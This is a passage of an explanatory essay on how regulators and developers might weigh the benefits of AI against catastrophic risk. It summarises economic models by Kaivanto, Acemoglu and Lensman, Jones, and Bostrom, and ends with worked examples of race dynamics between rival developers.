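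People also have to be able to act on what they learn. After a swine flu outbreak at an American army base in 1976, government scientists feared a pandemic. According to Hansen and Tickner, one member of an advisory committee suggested making a vaccine but storing it until the danger was clearer. Others feared that the flu would spread faster than the doses could be distributed, as it had in 1957. The government vaccinated 40 million people, but the pandemic never came, and the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease in about one in 100,000 to 200,000 of those vaccinated. Storing the vaccine would have avoided this, but the officials reasonably feared that they would learn of a pandemic too late to distribute it. Likewise, releasing an AI system and watching for trouble is sensible only if people can shut it down faster than the trouble spreads.

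### Stop, monitor or go

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, a working paper from Lancaster University, turns this reasoning into a rule for regulators. It uses the same two expected costs as the earlier formula for how sure a developer must be, but as a ratio:

(chance that the technology is safe × cost of wrongly stopping it) / (chance that it is harmful × cost of wrongly allowing it).

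If the ratio is very low, the regulator should stop the technology without waiting for better evidence. If it is very high, the regulator should let the technology go ahead. In between, better evidence could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor.

The width of the middle range depends on how well scientists can distinguish harmful technologies from safe ones. Suppose they have a rather weak test, on which harmful technologies score one standard deviation higher than safe ones on average. Suppose also the regulator ignores the test if it has less than a 1% chance of clearing a safe technology, or less than a 1% chance of catching a harmful one. By Kaivanto's formula, the regulator should stop anything with a ratio below about 1/17, allow anything above about 17, and monitor the rest.

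Suppose a technology has a 5% chance of being harmful, and wrongly stopping it would mean a loss of 500 units. If wrongly allowing it would mean a loss of 100 units, the expected loss from stopping it is 95 times the expected loss from allowing it, so it should go ahead. If wrongly allowing it would mean a loss of 12,500 units, that ratio falls to 0.76, and the regulator should monitor it. At a million units the ratio is about 0.01, and the regulator should stop the technology even though it is 95% likely to be safe.

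The middle range widens as the test improves and disappears if the test is useless, in which case the decision depends only on whether the ratio is above or below 1. Kaivanto thinks this helps to explain why debates about AI become polarised. People who don't trust the scientists will rely on their own estimates of the costs, so some will want to stop AI and others to remove every restriction, and neither group will see much point in monitoring.

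Regulators can keep a technology in the middle range by limiting the damage it could do. In a "regulatory sandbox", for example, a company tries out a product with a limited number of people for a limited time while officials watch. Kaivanto argues that this works for particular uses of AI but not for general-purpose models, because their uses are too open-ended for anyone to list all the costs. The same problem affects any attempt to set a threshold for frontier models by adding up expected costs.

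### How fast should AI go?

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be dangerous. They conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up as people learn about the risks. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly.

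This result depends on some industries being unable to go back to their old methods after a disaster. If they could all switch back at once, there would be much less reason to go slowly. It also depends on people learning about the danger while adoption is still limited. If they could learn only by using the technology widely, they would learn less from a slow start. The model is about adoption, so it supports controls on use, such as a later start in the riskiest industries, more than it supports FLI's rule against developing a system.

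In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks how long people should keep using AI if it makes them richer but might kill everyone. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. The expected loss each year is equivalent to 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption, less than the 10% gain, so people should go ahead. If the annual risk were 2%, the loss would be 12% and they should never start.

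As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. The timing depends on how quickly the benefits of extra wealth fade. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a 33% chance of extinction. Under another standard assumption, in which the benefits fade faster, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

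The gap between 33% and 4% comes entirely from an assumption about the value of money, and both figures depend on the risk being the same every year. In this example, nobody learns how to make AI safer, so a pause for research has no value.

Jones also finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI could help them live longer. Suppose that people have a 1% chance of dying each year and value each future year 1% less than the one before. If AI halved their annual chance of dying, the value of their remaining lives would rise by a third. A one-off extinction risk of 25% would cancel that gain.

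In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die without some enormous medical advance. If people have 40 years left on average, but could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence kept them as healthy as young adults, building it would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed them was below 97%.

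Even on these assumptions, waiting may be worthwhile. About 0.75% of the people alive today will die in the next year, and a delay would deprive them of their chance of a longer life. If the risk from superintelligence is 20%, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk to below about 19.4%. Waiting five years to cut the risk from 5% to 1%, as in the earlier example, would barely be worthwhile. In Bostrom's own models, it is often best to quickly develop the ability to build superintelligence and then pause briefly before full deployment, when he expects safety research to be most productive.

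The case for hurrying assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing, and it counts only people already alive. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. So his calculations can justify either hurrying or a very long delay, depending on whether they include future generations. Anyone who sets a numerical threshold for extinction risk has to decide whether to count future generations, a question FLI's letter doesn't address.

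### When rivals don't wait

All these calculations treat humanity as a single decision-maker that can stop when it wants to, but a rival may overtake a company that waits. Kaivanto notes that investors have seen frontier AI as a winner-takes-all market, which gives developers a reason to cut corners. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) and found that more teams can make a disaster more likely, and that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's progress.

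In the earlier example, a five-year wait cut the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 1%. Suppose that a rival has a 50% chance of building the system during those five years, with the original 5% risk, and that whoever builds it first prevents anyone else from doing so. Waiting then leaves an average risk of 3%, and is worthwhile only if a catastrophe would cause a loss of more than 25,000 units, twice as much as before. If the rival is careless and its system has a 10% risk, the average rises to 5.5%, so waiting makes a catastrophe more likely than the original 5%.

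This is the best argument for racing, but it works only if the winner stops the others. If the rival will build its own system regardless, a company that goes ahead adds a second danger. With a careless rival, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 14.5% if the company builds now and 10.9% if it waits. The company should still wait if the loss from a catastrophe would exceed about 13,900 units, which is close to the original figure. Developers who say they have to race should therefore explain how winning would stop their competitors.

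A company that waits can also reduce the danger from its rivals by publishing what it learns. If its research halved the careless rival's risk from 10% to 5%, the average risk in the winner-takes-all example would fall back to 3%, and waiting could be worthwhile again. Publishing safety research helps much less if rivals ignore it, or if it also reveals how to build the system faster.

Kaivanto cites Naudé and Dimitri (2020), who suggest that governments use public purchasing and taxes on AI to make a reckless race less attractive. A binding agreement would do more, because the break-even point would return to 12,500 units if every developer capable of building the system waited. But the agreement would have to include the careless rival, who has the least reason to sign.
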